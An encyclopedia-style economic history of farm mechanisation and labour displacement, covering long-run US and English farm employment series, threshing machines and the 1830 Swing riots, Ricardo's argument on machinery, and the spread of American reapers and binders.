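# Farm Mechanisation and Fertiliser as a Precedent for Labour Displacement

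## Farm work before machines, and how the change is measured

Farm mechanisation is the use of machines to do farm work previously done by people or animals. Between about 1800 and 1970, machines and manufactured fertiliser let a small and shrinking share of the workforce feed growing populations in Europe and North America. Most people who had worked on farms, or their children, ended up in other jobs. Economists often cite this history as evidence that automation does not end work, while others cite it to show how badly a transition can go for the people who live through it. In the 2020s, both groups apply it to artificial intelligence.

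About three in four workers in the United States farmed in 1800, and about one in seventy does now. In England the decline began earlier and from a lower share. About 43 per cent of men in England and Wales worked in agriculture in 1761, and 11 per cent did in 1911. By 2011, about 1 per cent of all workers did.

### The long series

The best American record combines two studies. Lebergott (1966), in *Labor Force and Employment, 1800–1960*, estimated the labour force decade by decade, counting free and enslaved workers aged ten and over. Weiss (1992), in *U. S. Labor Force Estimates and Economic Growth, 1800-1860*, reworked the early decades state by state with the same coverage. The table uses Weiss's figures up to 1860 and Lebergott's from 1880 to 1960. The last row comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the US government's employment statistics agency, which counts people aged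 16 and over. "Farm share" means the percentage of all workers who farm, and "farm numbers" means the number of people who farm.

| Year | US farm share | US farm numbers (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 74.4% | 1.3 |
| 1820 | 71.4% | 2.2 |
| 1840 | 67.2% | 3.9 |
| 1860 | 55.8% | 6.3 |
| 1880 | 51.3% | 8.9 |
| 1900 | 40.2% | 11.7 |
| 1910 | 31.4% | 11.8 |
| 1920 | 25.9% | 10.8 |
| 1940 | 17.0% | 9.6 |
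| 1960 | 8.1% | 6.0 |
| 2024 | 1.4% | 2.3 |

The columns behave very differently. The share falls at every step, while the number of farmers rises ninefold up to 1910 and only then turns down. As late as 1940 more Americans farmed than in 1880. (In October 2026 BLS counted about 2.5 million, though one month in the harvest season is a poor guide to a year.)

Lebergott and Weiss disagree most about the early decades. Lebergott's series, as later revised, starts at 83.3 per cent and falls quickly between 1820 and 1840, while Weiss's falls slowly until the 1840s. Part of the gap comes from how they counted enslaved people. Lebergott counted nearly nine in ten of those in the countryside as farm workers, whereas Weiss used county returns from 1820 and 1840 and arrived at about three in four. For 1850, Weiss also counted as farm workers some 630,000 people whom the census had listed only as "laborer".

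The choice between Lebergott's and Weiss's figures affects when farm productivity seems to have begun growing quickly. Lebergott's figures show output per farm worker rising by 47 per cent between 1800 and 1860, with two-thirds of the gain between 1820 and 1840, before most farms had any new machine. Weiss's show a smaller gain, with only about a third of it in those twenty years. Weiss (1991), in *Long Term Changes in U.S. Agricultural Output per Worker, 1800 to 1900*, found noticeably faster growth after the Civil War than before it. Weiss's series looks more reliable, because its decade-to-decade changes closely track those in the rural share of the population (a correlation of 0.91), as one would expect, while Lebergott's hardly do (0.24).

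The sources mostly agree on the farm share after 1900. BLS's *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date* implies a share of 10.4 per cent in 1955, which falls between Lebergott's figures for 1950 and 1960. Popular figures are also close, such as the 41 per cent for 1900 in Quartz's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed*. The sources differ more for 1880. *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024) gives a little over 40 per cent, while Lebergott gives 51. Deming, Ong and Summers count only people aged 18 to 64, which leaves out farm children and old farmers.

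The standard long series for England and Wales comes from a Cambridge project on occupations and covers only men. Shaw-Taylor (2024), in *How important was agriculture before and during the Industrial Revolution?*, puts the share of men working in farming at 64 per cent in 1601, 47 in 1701, 43 in 1761, 42 in 1813–20, 28 in 1851 and 11 in 1911. No census recorded occupations before the nineteenth century, so the project uses baptism registers, wills and the inventories that executors drew up after a death. Farmers were about twenty times as likely as labourers to leave a will or inventory, so Sebastian Keibek, a doctoral student on the project, compared wills with baptism registers in parishes where both survive and reweighted every occupation to correct for this. Women appear only from 1851 because earlier documents seldom give their work, as Shaw-Taylor (2026) explains in *The occupational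 structure of Britain c.1379-1911*. *After 170 years of labour market change*, from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), puts farming's share of all workers at 1 per cent in 2011.

The share of English workers in farming fell from 64 per cent in 1601 to 1 per cent. About a third of that fall came before 1761, when farms had almost no modern machinery. The share then barely changed for half a century and began falling again after about 1820. Mechanisation therefore explains only part of the fall.

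Other English figures are lower, mainly because they include women, who were less likely than men to work in farming. Broadberry, Campbell and van Leeuwen (2011), in *The Sectoral Distribution of the Labour Force and Labour Productivity in Britain*, put 30.8 per cent of all workers in farming in 1801 and 23.5 per cent in 1851, when the share was 27.2 per cent for men and 15.6 per cent for women. Census counts for England alone, in Vision of Britain's *Simplified Industrial Structure (7-way)*, work out at about 22 per cent in 1841, 7.7 per cent in 1911 and 0.8 per cent in 2021.

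Historians also disagree about how many people worked in farming and when they left it. Broadberry and colleagues attribute to the Cambridge researchers an estimate that 35.4 per cent of men worked in farming in 1813–20, but Shaw-Taylor now reports 42 per cent. For their own 1801 figure, Broadberry and colleagues divide some 600,000 families of "labourers, cottagers and paupers" between farming and industry using a ratio from military surveys of three districts in 1522, which is weak evidence for a national estimate. The economic historian Gregory Clark argues that the main move out of farming came after the late eighteenth century. Broadberry and colleagues reply that so late a start is hard to reconcile with the dramatic growth of English towns in the seventeenth century.

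In Britain too, numbers and shares moved in opposite directions between 1600 and 1851. Shaw-Taylor estimates that 1.7 times as many people farmed at the end of that period as at the start, while the share of men in farming more than halved. In the British figures that Lebergott set beside the American ones, the number of people in farming peaks at about 2.0 million around 1851 and falls to 1.4 million by 1901. Current counts also differ by source. *Agriculture in the United Kingdom 2025* (2026), from Defra, the British farm ministry, gives 446,000 people working on commercial farms. The OECD figure in FRED's *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics* (2026) is only 290,000, even though it includes forestry and fishing. The gap is probably because farm surveys include part-timers and spouses whose main job, if they have one, is elsewhere.

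### The hand-worked year

On a grain farm without machines, the harvest was the bottleneck of the year. In autumn and again in early spring, men ploughed behind horses or oxen, walking the length of every furrow. A sower then scattered seed by hand, and a harrow dragged across the field covered it with soil. Weeding took up the late spring. The whole crop then ripened at about the same time. Ripe grain drops out of the ear and wet grain sprouts in it, so a farmer had perhaps a few weeks to cut the field with sickles or scythes, bind the stalks into sheaves, stand the sheaves up to dry and cart them under cover. Women, children, and townspeople who did other work the rest of the year joined in, at the highest wages of the season.

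Sheaves could be stored after the harvest, so labourers threshed them through the winter. They beat the grain loose on a barn floor with a flail, two sticks joined by a leather thong, and then separated it from the chaff. The work was dull, dusty, and steady. In much of England it was the main paid work between November and spring, so its loss to machines hit labourers hard. Deming and colleagues put the labour saving from American steam threshing, which began in the 1860s, at more than a hundredfold, though farmers took about half a century to adopt it widely.

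A machine's effect depended on the season in which it saved labour. A family could usually plough and sow more land than it could reap, so the harvest limited how many acres each worker could manage. Faster reaping machines raised that limit, while faster threshing machines reduced winter work without changing it.

In England most farmers rented their land and hired labourers to work it. Broadberry and colleagues use a table of families for about 1801 that lists 320,000 under agriculture, and they assign about 384,000 more families to it from the labouring poor. On their assumptions, women made up a little over a fifth of the farm workforce. *Agricultural workforce in England at 1 June 2025* (2025) shows that farmers, their business partners, directors and spouses have since become the majority, at 60 per cent of the 279,000 people working on English farms.

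Land was easy to get in the northern United States, so people who might have hired themselves out farmed for themselves instead. As a result, according to Carter's chapter *Labor* in *Historical Statistics of the United States*, family farms were the norm, hired hands were expensive, and anyone who wanted to expand had a strong reason to buy equipment. The South was the main exception. Lebergott counts 2.3 million enslaved workers in 1860, about a fifth of the American labour force, most of them on farms and plantations. After emancipation, many Black families worked the same land as tenants, often giving the owner a share of the crop as rent.

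Who gained from a machine depended on these arrangements. A family that owned its farm and bought a reaper kept the benefit, at least until crop prices fell. An English labourer whose employer bought a threshing machine lost a winter's wages. A tenant could lose both farm and house. Enslaved workers were paid no wages and had no right to leave for paid work elsewhere.

### Output per worker, yield and acres

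Labour productivity is output per worker, or per hour worked. Yield is output per acre or hectare of land. A simple identity connects them:

output per worker = yield × acres per worker

A worker who farms 10 acres at 20 bushels an acre produces 200 bushels a year. A reaper that lets the same worker handle 20 acres doubles output to 400 bushels, and so does a fertiliser that doubles the yield on the original 10. Economists call the reaper labour-saving, because each worker farms more land, and the fertiliser land-saving, because each acre yields more. Both double output per worker, but they affect jobs differently in a district with a fixed amount of land. The reaper lets half the workers farm all of it and bring in the same harvest as before. The fertiliser doubles the harvest and leaves everyone with land to work, so jobs are lost only if buyers will not take the extra grain at a price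 that covers the cost of growing it.

The identity is true by definition and does not explain causes. It does separate machines from fertiliser, which is useful because both raise output per worker and people often lump them together. Using it also helps avoid mistaking a rise in output per worker for a fall in jobs. Broadberry and colleagues estimate that British farm output grew 3.4-fold between 1700 and 1851 while the farm workforce grew by half, so each worker produced about 2.3 times as much.

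How many farmers a country needs depends on productivity and on how much food people want. Consider a closed economy, one without foreign trade, that has 100 workers, 80 of them on farms. Let each farm worker produce one unit of food, so that output is 80 units. Now suppose output per farm worker quadruples and the demand for food rises by half, to 120 units:

farm workers needed = food demanded ÷ output per farm worker = 120 ÷ 4 = 30

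In a workforce of 100, the farm share has dropped from 80 per cent to 30, so 50 people have to find other work. If the population also doubles, there are 200 workers, demand is 240 units, and farms need 60 people. The farm share is still 30 per cent, but the number of farm workers has fallen only from 80 to 60. If the population triples, farms need 90 workers, more than at the start.

Something like the tripling case happened in America between 1800 and 1910. The labour force grew about 22-fold, so the number of farm workers rose ninefold even as farming's share of the labour force fell from 74 per cent to 31. Most of the additional workers took jobs outside farming. Some farmers still lost their livelihoods, but the national total of farm workers began its long fall only after 1910. That fall is the part of the history that most resembles the loss of an occupation.

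Trade weakens the link between farm productivity and the share of workers in farming. A country that imports food can reduce that share without any gain in farm productivity, and one that exports food can keep more farmers than it needs to feed its own people. Shaw-Taylor treats the decline in England's farm share up to 1851 as good evidence of rising farm productivity because imports were not yet a major part of the diet. The same inference would be much weaker for the decades after.

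### Why people leave

The example assumed that food demand rises by only half while output per farm worker quadruples. Two regularities support the assumption about demand. Households spend a smaller fraction of their income on food as they grow richer, a pattern called Engel's law after the nineteenth-century German statistician Ernst Engel. People also buy only a little more food when it gets cheaper, so its price elasticity of demand (the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent) is low.

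In the example, if the price of food falls to a quarter, in line with the labour needed to grow it, and purchases rise by half for that reason alone, the elasticity is about 0.3. With an elasticity of exactly 1, purchases would quadruple to 320 units and the farms would still need all 80 workers. Above 1, they would need more than 80. The number of farm jobs therefore depended on how demand for food responded to lower prices as much as on how much labour the new methods saved.

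Displacement, or push, means that workers leave a job because a machine or lower demand has reduced the need for them. Pull means that they leave for better-paid work elsewhere. In a case of pure pull, a factory opens, the farmhands go, and the farmer buys a machine because nobody is left to do the work. The farm share falls identically in both cases, so the long series does not show why workers left.

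Carter notes that during the Great Depression of the 1930s, farming gave work to people who could find none in other sectors, and the decline in farm employment paused. Lebergott's decade totals show only a slowdown: farm employment fell 9 per cent in the 1930s, then 18 per cent in the 1940s and 24 per cent in the 1950s, when jobs in town were plentiful. That pattern suggests that the pull of town jobs explains a good deal of the decline, but it is far from proof, since farmers were also buying more machinery after 1940.

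Economists call the movement of work from farming to industry and then to services structural transformation, though the shift does not always follow that order. Shaw-Taylor finds that in Britain manufacturing's share of working men grew only very slightly across the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and that the key shift during the Industrial Revolution was from agriculture into services. In the ONS figures, services rose from 33 to 81 per cent of employment between 1841 and 2011, while manufacturing fell from 36 to 9 per cent. In the United States, by Carter's account, clerical and sales jobs rose from 3.4 per cent of the labour force in 1870 to 25.6 per cent in 1990. Some of the growth came from new tasks, meaning work for people that did not exist before a given technology. Deming and colleagues give the example of the electrical engineer, a job that could not exist before electricity.

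Such figures are snapshots of a population, though, and do not follow individuals from one job to the next. A country can end up with fewer ploughmen and more clerks even if no ploughman became a clerk. To learn how a machine affected the people near it, researchers compare places that adopted it early with places that adopted it late, but push and pull are hard to separate here too. If counties with many tractors lost many farmhands, the tractors may have displaced them, or farmers may have bought tractors because the hands were already leaving.

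One remedy is an instrumental variable, a factor such as soil type that affects where farmers adopted a machine and affects the outcome only through that adoption. Comparing counties by soil type then isolates the part of adoption unrelated to workers' own decisions to leave. The second condition may not hold, because soil that suits a machine could also have made a county richer or poorer for other reasons, and no statistical test can fully rule that out.

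## Threshing machines and the Swing riots in England, 1786–1834

The threshing machine was the first machine to replace a large amount of paid work on English farms. Threshing had been farm labourers' main winter job, and in 1830 labourers across the south and east of the country smashed hundreds of the machines. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, call the Swing riots the largest wave of unrest in English history and provide the best evidence on how far the machines caused them.

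### How the machine worked

Andrew Meikle, a Scottish millwright, built the first successful threshing machine in 1786. A worker laid the cut crop on a sloping board and fed it, ears first, between two rollers. Bars on a large, fast-spinning drum behind the rollers then beat the grain out of the ears. Later versions had a rake that lifted the straw clear, a screen that the grain dropped through, and a winnowing machine underneath that blew away the chaff. Horses walking in a circle usually turned the drum, though some farms used water and a few used wind or steam.

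Other inventors of the period had failed. One built a mechanical flail that tended to fall apart, and another built a mill that ground the grain off the straw and probably made coarse flour. In *The Progress of the Early Threshing Machine* (1975), the historian Stuart Macdonald attributes Meikle's success to the size of the drum, which could beat hard and fast without wrecking the machine.

With a horse-powered machine, each worker threshed about five times as much wheat per hour as with a flail, and with a water-powered machine about ten times as much. Caprettini and Voth took these figures from county surveys of farming, the *General Views of Agriculture*. According to the appendix to the 2019 version of *Rage against the machines*, the figures are based on only 24 horse-powered machines and three water-powered ones. Hand-cranked machines saved no labour. Macdonald distrusts contemporary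 figures because enthusiasts and opponents reported wildly different results for similar machines. One four-horse machine supposedly threshed a quarter of grain (eight bushels) for 7d, while another cost over a shilling for the same amount. The saving was certainly large, but the fivefold figure is only a rough average.

### Who bought it, and who lost winter work

Early machines were expensive and often broke down. Macdonald gives a typical price of £100 to £150, at a time when £15 would have been exorbitant for a plough or a cart. A surveyor in Warwickshire in 1815 thought a sound four-horse machine cost at least £250. There were no large manufacturers, so local millwrights and blacksmiths copied what they had seen, sometimes badly. According to Caprettini and Voth, adoption sped up from about 1810, when prices fell and the machines became more reliable.

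Northern farmers adopted threshing machines much earlier than southern ones. Collins reports in *The Diffusion of the Threshing Machine in Britain, 1790-1880* that by 1815 the machines were standard on most large grain farms in northern England and southern Scotland. Macdonald finds that southern farmers held back, and he thinks the price of labour is the most convincing explanation. In the north, a Durham farmer complained in 1791 that he could hardly hire anyone, since men earned far more in a few hours loading coal onto ships. In the south, labour was cheap except during the wars with France. When peace came in 1815, wages fell, while machines and horses stayed almost as expensive as before. Southern farmers therefore had less reason to buy a machine just when, by Caprettini and Voth's account, more of them were doing so. Some bought small, cheap machines that worked poorly.

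Threshing had provided up to half of a southern labourer's winter income. One Canterbury landowner said the barns in his parish, which had no machines, would keep at least fifteen men threshing until May. The threshing machine needed only horses, women and boys to run it, so it created no skilled jobs for the men it replaced.

Under the Poor Laws, each parish taxed local property to support people who could not support themselves. A farmer who bought a threshing machine kept all the savings in wages but shared the cost of supporting the unemployed with the parish's other ratepayers. William Marshall, who reviewed the county surveys, wrote in 1815 that where labour was plentiful the machines were "parochial evils", even if they were profitable for large farmers.

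### Ricardo changes his mind

In 1821 the economist David Ricardo added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He had previously believed that labour-saving machines benefited everyone, apart from the inconvenience of changing jobs. He had reasoned that if stocking-makers could produce four times as many stockings and buyers wanted only twice as many, some workers would lose their jobs, but their employer would still have the capital that had paid them and would use it to hire people to make something else. Ricardo never doubted that buyers would want these other goods. He agreed with Adam Smith that the stomach limits the desire for food, while the desire for other goods has no obvious limit.

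He came to doubt whether there would still be money for wages. In his example, a capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 for wages. The workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000 a year, which replaces the wages and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year, the capitalist has half the workers build a machine instead.

| | Before | Year of building | Afterwards |
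|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Value of the machine at year's end | none | £7,500 | £7,500 |

The capitalist has lost nothing by the end of the year spent building the machine, because the machine and that year's food are each worth £7,500. But after he takes his usual £2,000 in profit, only £5,500 is left for wages. If each worker earns £25 a year, employment drops from 520 people to 220. In Ricardo's terms, the net produce (profit and rent) has not fallen, while the gross produce (everything made) has halved. Employers care about the net produce, but how many people they can employ depends on the gross produce. Ricardo concluded that the workers' belief that machines often harmed them "is not founded on prejudice and error".

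Ricardo's example holds only if the capitalist pays for the machine out of funds that would otherwise have paid wages, and total output falls as a result. If the machine raises output enough, everyone can stay in work. Ricardo also assumed a sudden invention that spread widely. He thought real inventions came gradually and were mostly funded from new savings, and that higher profits would in time produce enough saving to restore the demand for labour. He opposed discouraging machinery because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody in England.

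Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, identified the further assumptions needed to reproduce Ricardo's exact numbers. In their main version, the economy is not growing, everyone consumes only grain, and the machine suits land of better quality than the worst in use. The return on capital then stays at 10 per cent, and landlords collect the extra output as rent. If landlords instead spend their rents on handmade luxuries, some of the lost jobs come back. To replace all of them, rents in the model would have to rise from 1,100 units of grain to 9,350. Freni and Salvadori do not think these strict assumptions make the harm rare, because they serve mainly to isolate the effect.

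A shorter example in the same chapter fits threshing better. A farmer employs a hundred men and finds that he would get a better return by feeding horses the food that now supports fifty of them. When he switches, the fifty men lose their jobs even though the farm produces more. Feed replaces wages every year, much as it did on a farm with a horse-driven thresher, so this case does not depend on a costly year of building. Ricardo thought such men could not find other farm work but might become servants or go into manufacturing. Whether they could do so depended on where they lived.

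Other economists disagreed with his conclusion. J. R. McCulloch argued in a textbook of 1830, the year the riots began, that better machinery sometimes forced workers to change jobs but usually increased the demand for labour.

### The riots and the machines

The riots began in August 1830 around Elham, a village in Kent, and spread across southern and eastern England. Rioters set fire to farms, broke machines, confronted local authorities and sent threatening letters signed with the invented name "Captain Swing". By the end of 1832 there had been more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties, about four-fifths of them before May 1831. In the second half of 1830 alone, rioters attacked 514 threshing machines. The harvest had been poor, the spring and summer unusually wet, and news had arrived of revolutions in France and Belgium.

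To test whether threshing machines contributed to the riots, Caprettini and Voth compared 9,674 parishes in England and Wales. No one had counted the machines at the time, so they searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for advertisements that mentioned one. Most of these offered a farm for sale or rent with a machine among its equipment. They found 549 advertisements from 466 parishes and added the machines described in the *General Views*. For the riots, they used a database that local historians had built from court records and newspapers, in which a single fire or threatening letter counts as a riot.

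Riots broke out in 13.6 per cent of parishes with no recorded threshing machine and in 26.1 per cent of parishes with one. After controlling for population, occupations and distance from Elham, each additional machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots. The average parish had 0.31 riots.

Parishes with threshing machines also had higher unemployment in winter, though not in summer. Caprettini and Voth give winter unemployment as 5.5 per cent in parishes without machines and 7.6 per cent in parishes with them. These appear to be mislabelled figures for the gap between winter and summer unemployment, because their summary table puts average winter unemployment at 12.8 per cent and the average gap at 5.5 points. The 2019 appendix also gives 5.5 as the gap, and shows it about two points wider where there was a machine. The evidence covers only 574 parishes, and it may understate the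 effect because the survey was taken after the riots, when many machines had already been destroyed.

A correlation between machines and riots could understate the machines' effect if farmers avoided buying them where they feared trouble, or overstate it if something else encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used heavy clay soil as an instrumental variable. Early machines were profitable only for threshing wheat, since oats and barley were cheaper to thresh by hand, and English farmers preferred to grow wheat on lighter soils. Heavy soil should thus have discouraged the use of machines without otherwise affecting riots.

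The calculation is simple. Compared with a parish of entirely light soil, and with other characteristics held equal, a parish of entirely heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots:

0.218 ÷ 0.034 ≈ 6.4 riots per machine

With an allowance for differences between regions, the answer is 6.6. Comparing only parishes within the same county brings it down to 4.4.

### Testing the estimate

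The instrumented figure is about sixteen times the simple one. Caprettini and Voth point to farmers' fear of riots and errors in the count of machines, both of which would make the simple figure too low. The errors are large, since rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, only 36 of which had ever had an advertisement for one.

Missing machines also make the instrumented figure too high if it is read as the effect of one real machine. If the newspapers recorded only about one machine in nine everywhere, the true difference between light and heavy parishes was nine times 0.034, and each real machine added about 0.7 of a riot. This rough correction leaves the instrumented figure at about twice the simple one, which is much easier to believe.

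Even so, the estimate implies too many riots. The sample contains about 600 recorded machines and just under 3,000 riots, but at 6.4 riots per machine, the machines would account for some 3,800. The estimate may be too high because machines had larger effects in places where farmers' decisions to buy them depended on the soil. It could also be too high by chance, since the margin of error runs from about 3 to 9.5 riots per machine. At the bottom of that range, machines would account for roughly three in five riots.

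Soil may also have affected riots in other ways. Wheat-growing parishes, for example, could have relied more on hired labour and so been more vulnerable to a bad winter. Caprettini and Voth found that parishes with heavy and light soil had similar populations, occupations, spending on the poor and shares of land under cereals. These parishes also had similar numbers of riots before 1830, but this is a weak check because the newspapers yielded only 679 arsons and machine attacks in the previous seven decades. According to the 2019 appendix, the result would lose statistical significance only if a direct effect of soil explained about three-quarters of the link between soil and riots.

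Controlling for the weather of 1830 barely changes the simple estimate of the link between threshing machines and riots. Contagion clearly mattered, since parishes nearer Elham rioted more, but the link with machines remains after allowing for distance. The Poor Laws are harder to rule out. Many historians blame the unrest on the strain on poor relief, and Caprettini and Voth lacked the data to control for this strain or for Irish immigration across the whole sample.

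Macdonald, writing decades earlier, thought threshing machines were a focal point for discontent more than a major cause of it. Some of the newer evidence fits that view. Only about one incident in six was an attack on a threshing machine, and about nine in ten of the parishes that rioted had no recorded machine. However, many of those parishes must have had unrecorded machines, and parishes with recorded machines had more fires and other disturbances as well as more machine-breaking. The soil comparison makes it likely that machines caused a substantial part of the unrest, but it cannot show how large a part.

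### Towns and common land

The link between machines and riots was about three times stronger in parishes far from manufacturing towns. It was 0.54 riots per machine in the more distant half of the sample and 0.17 in the nearer half, according to the 2019 appendix. Caprettini and Voth suggest that labourers near towns could leave for other work, while those further away had little choice but to stay and protest.

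The north of England had adopted threshing machines earliest, but Macdonald notes that it had no riots. Northern farmers had often bought the machines because workers were already scarce, so few workers were competing for the work the machines did.

Enclosure seems to have made riots over threshing machines more likely. In previous decades, landowners had divided much of England's common land into private fields. Labourers who had kept a cow or a few sheep on the common lost that income and came to depend almost entirely on wages. In the areas with the most enclosure, each threshing machine was associated with 0.62 more riots, compared with 0.22 elsewhere.

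Caprettini and Voth call both results suggestive because they rest on simple correlations. When they split the sample, soil predicted machines too weakly in some groups to serve as an instrument. Parishes near towns may also have differed from remote ones in many other ways, and the enclosure figures cover whole districts, so parishes in the same district share the same value.

### Repression, relief and the machine's return

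The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. According to the local-history site Dark Oxfordshire, nearly 2,000 people were tried, 19 were hanged, and many hundreds more were imprisoned or transported to the colonies.

The government also set up a royal commission on the Poor Laws in 1832. Its questionnaire asked parishes how many labourers were out of work in summer and in winter, and Caprettini and Voth took their unemployment figures from the replies. The Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 then made relief harsher. It grouped parishes into unions and aimed to make able-bodied people enter a workhouse to get help. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), Voth, by contrast, concluded from the riots that the more jobs technology destroys, the more a country needs a welfare system that protects the people who lose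 them.

It is uncertain whether the riots delayed the spread of threshing machines. An abstract for the working paper by Caprettini and Voth (2017) states that adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. The claim seems to have been added in a later revision, since the abstract of their January 2017 draft does not contain it and the online record was last revised in October 2019. The December 2019 version no longer contains it. Neither that version, including its appendix, nor the published article analyses later adoption or patents or explains why the claim was dropped, so it should not count as a finding of the study.

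Macdonald counts 21 patents for threshing machines between 1789 and 1817 and none from 1818 to 1840. Patenting therefore stopped twelve years before the riots, so they can't explain why it stopped. He attributes the lack of patents to cheap labour and the bad reputation of the small machines used in the south. He adds that some southern farmers hardly seemed sorry to lose their machines.

Threshing machines returned to the south in a portable form that suited smaller farms. Contractors hauled them from farm to farm and charged by the quarter of grain, so many farmers shared the cost of a good machine. The engineering firm Ransomes brought out a portable steam thresher in 1841. Flails were still common in the south then, half a century after northern farmers had begun to give them up. Collins dates the last phase of the machine's spread to 1851–80, when many farm workers were leaving for the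 towns.

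## Ploughs, reapers and binders in North America, 1830–1910

Farmers in the northern United States, like those in the north of England, paid high wages to hired workers, but they also had cheap land to the west. Between about 1840 and 1910 they replaced most of their hand tools for growing wheat with horse-drawn machines, and the labour needed per bushel fell by between half and three-quarters.

### From the steel plough to the combine

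Heavy, sticky prairie soil clung to wooden and cast-iron ploughs, so ploughmen had to keep stopping to scrape it off. In 1837, according to History News Network's *The West*, John Deere of Illinois brought out a plough that the soil slid off, with a steel blade and a smooth mouldboard, the curved plate that turns the soil over. By 1900, according to an account reproduced by the Minnesota Historical Society, four horses could pull a gang plough that turned four furrows at once, and seed drills had replaced sowing by hand.

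Parker and Klein (1966), in *Productivity Growth in Grain Production in the United States, 1840–60 and 1900–10*, estimate that ploughing, harrowing and sowing an acre of wheat took 13.6 hours in 1839 and 5.5 hours in 1907–11. Most of that saving came in the West, while the figure hardly changed in the South. Harvesting was still the bottleneck, and farmers did it with hand tools.

The best of those tools was the cradle, a scythe with wooden fingers that laid the cut stalks in a row. A man with a cradle cut about two acres a day and kept a second worker busy tying the stalks into sheaves and standing them in shocks to dry, according to *Cost of Harvesting Wheat by Different Methods* (Yerkes and Church, 1918). Obed Hussey patented a mechanical reaper in 1833, and Cyrus McCormick patented his a year later. As horses pulled the reaper, its wheel drove a toothed blade from side to side, and a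 turning reel pressed the stalks against the blade so that they fell onto a platform. A man raked them off in bunches. Other workers still had to follow and tie every bunch by hand, so binding now limited how fast the harvest could go.

The self-binder, which spread from about 1880, gathered the stalks, tied them with twine and dropped the finished sheaf. Yerkes and Church collected 235 reports from farmers who used one. A single driver with three horses and a six-foot binder cut and bound about 11 acres in a ten-hour day, or 17 with four horses and an eight-foot binder. People still had to stand the sheaves in shocks, but by Parker and Klein's figures, total harvest labour on an acre of wheat fell from 13.9 hours to 2.4.

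That left more sheaves to thresh. Threshing machines handled 20 to 25 bushels an hour in the 1840s and 750 to 800 bushels a day in the 1880s. They needed a large crew. The novelist Hamlin Garland, quoted by the Minnesota Historical Society, remembered wagons feeding the machine from each side while a boy with two horses dragged the straw away for burning.

The combine cut and threshed grain in one pass, which eliminated sheaves. Before 1910 it was used mainly in the dry Far West. Elsewhere, a farmer with a binder could start cutting one to two weeks earlier than with a combine, which had to wait until the standing crop was ripe. The binder cut the grain while it was still soft, and the grain then ripened in the shock, fairly safe from storms. Yerkes and Church thought this advantage very valuable. Parker and Klein's figures work out at 0.43 hours of labour per bushel in California and the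 Pacific Northwest, against 0.76 in the corn belt from Ohio to Iowa, though higher yields explain some of the gap. The country had only about 1,000 combines in 1910, and most farmers who later bought one already had a tractor to pull it.

Machines saved much less labour in harvesting maize (American corn) than in growing it. A horse-drawn cultivator replaced the hoe, and work before the harvest fell from 61 hours an acre to 18. Picking the ears took 8 hours in 1839 and still took 7 in 1907–11, because nobody had built a satisfactory machine for it.

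### How many hours the machines saved

The longest series on labour in wheat comes from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). These are the figures in USDA's *Labor Used to Produce Field Crops*, published in 1964:

| Period | Hours per acre | Bushels per acre | Hours per 100 bushels |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1800 | 56 | 15 | 373 |
| About 1840 | 35 | 15 | 233 |
| About 1880 | 20 | 13.2 | 152 |
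| About 1900 | 15 | 13.9 | 108 |
| 1910–14 | 15.2 | 14.4 | 106 |

Hours per acre had fallen by more than a third by 1840, before manufacturers sold many reapers. The rows for 1800 and 1840 are weak, though, because USDA had no national yield statistics for those years and assumed 15 bushels per acre for both.

Parker and Klein worked from the records of individual farms. For 1839 they used prize-winning farmers' reports to state agricultural societies in the Northeast and plantation accounts in the South, but they had few cases from the West. For 1907–11 they had much better material, from USDA and state cost studies and a 1930s survey that asked about earlier methods. They estimated 317 hours per 100 bushels in 1839 and 76 in 1907–11, a fourfold gain in output per hour. USDA's figures show a gain of only a little more than twofold over the same period.

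Parker and Klein's figures for 1840 come to about 36 hours of labour per acre of wheat, including threshing, and USDA's figure is 35. Their yield figures differ. Parker and Klein used 11.3 bushels an acre, which they got by projecting state yields for 1866–75 back to 1839. At the later date the labour figures differ, with 11 hours an acre in Parker and Klein and 15 in USDA. Some of this gap probably comes from hauling, since USDA counts the time spent taking the crop to storage and local markets and Parker and Klein do not. Neither source counts time spent repairing machines. The evidence supports only a rough estimate that an hour of labour produced two to four times as much wheat at the later date as in 1840.

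### When a reaper paid for itself

Reapers first sold in large numbers twenty years after the first patents. An economic-history article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond gives the traditional explanation that the Crimean War held back Russian grain in the mid-1850s, wheat prices jumped, and farmers bought reapers. In the 1960s, the Stanford economist Paul David argued instead that most American farms had been too small for a reaper to be worth its price.

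A reaper costs about the same to own whether it cuts ten acres a year or a hundred, while the wages it saves grow with every acre. There is therefore a threshold, the acreage at which the saving just covers the cost:

break-even acreage = yearly cost of owning the machine ÷ net saving per acre

Yerkes and Church give enough detail to work out the yearly cost of owning a six-foot binder. The machine cost $125 and lasted about 15 years, so it lost $8.33 of its value each year. Interest at 6 per cent on half the price, the average sum tied up in the machine, adds $3.75. Repairs add $1.67, bringing the total to $13.75 a year.

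Harvesting an acre by hand took one day of labour, half of it cutting and half binding and shocking. With a binder it took about 0.3 of a day, if one takes Parker and Klein's three hours an acre for the corn belt. At $2 a day, the 0.7 of a day saved was worth $1.40. Horses and twine cost about 33 cents each per acre, which leaves a net saving of 74 cents:

$13.75 ÷ $0.74 ≈ 19 acres

The threshold depends heavily on wages, rising to 35 acres at $1.50 a day and falling below 10 at $3. The prices are from the 1910s, for a much better machine than the reapers of the 1850s, so the calculation illustrates David's model but does not test it. His own explanation was that farms were getting bigger as grain growing moved from the East to the Midwest, and that the threshold was falling because Midwestern wages were rising relative to the price of a reaper.

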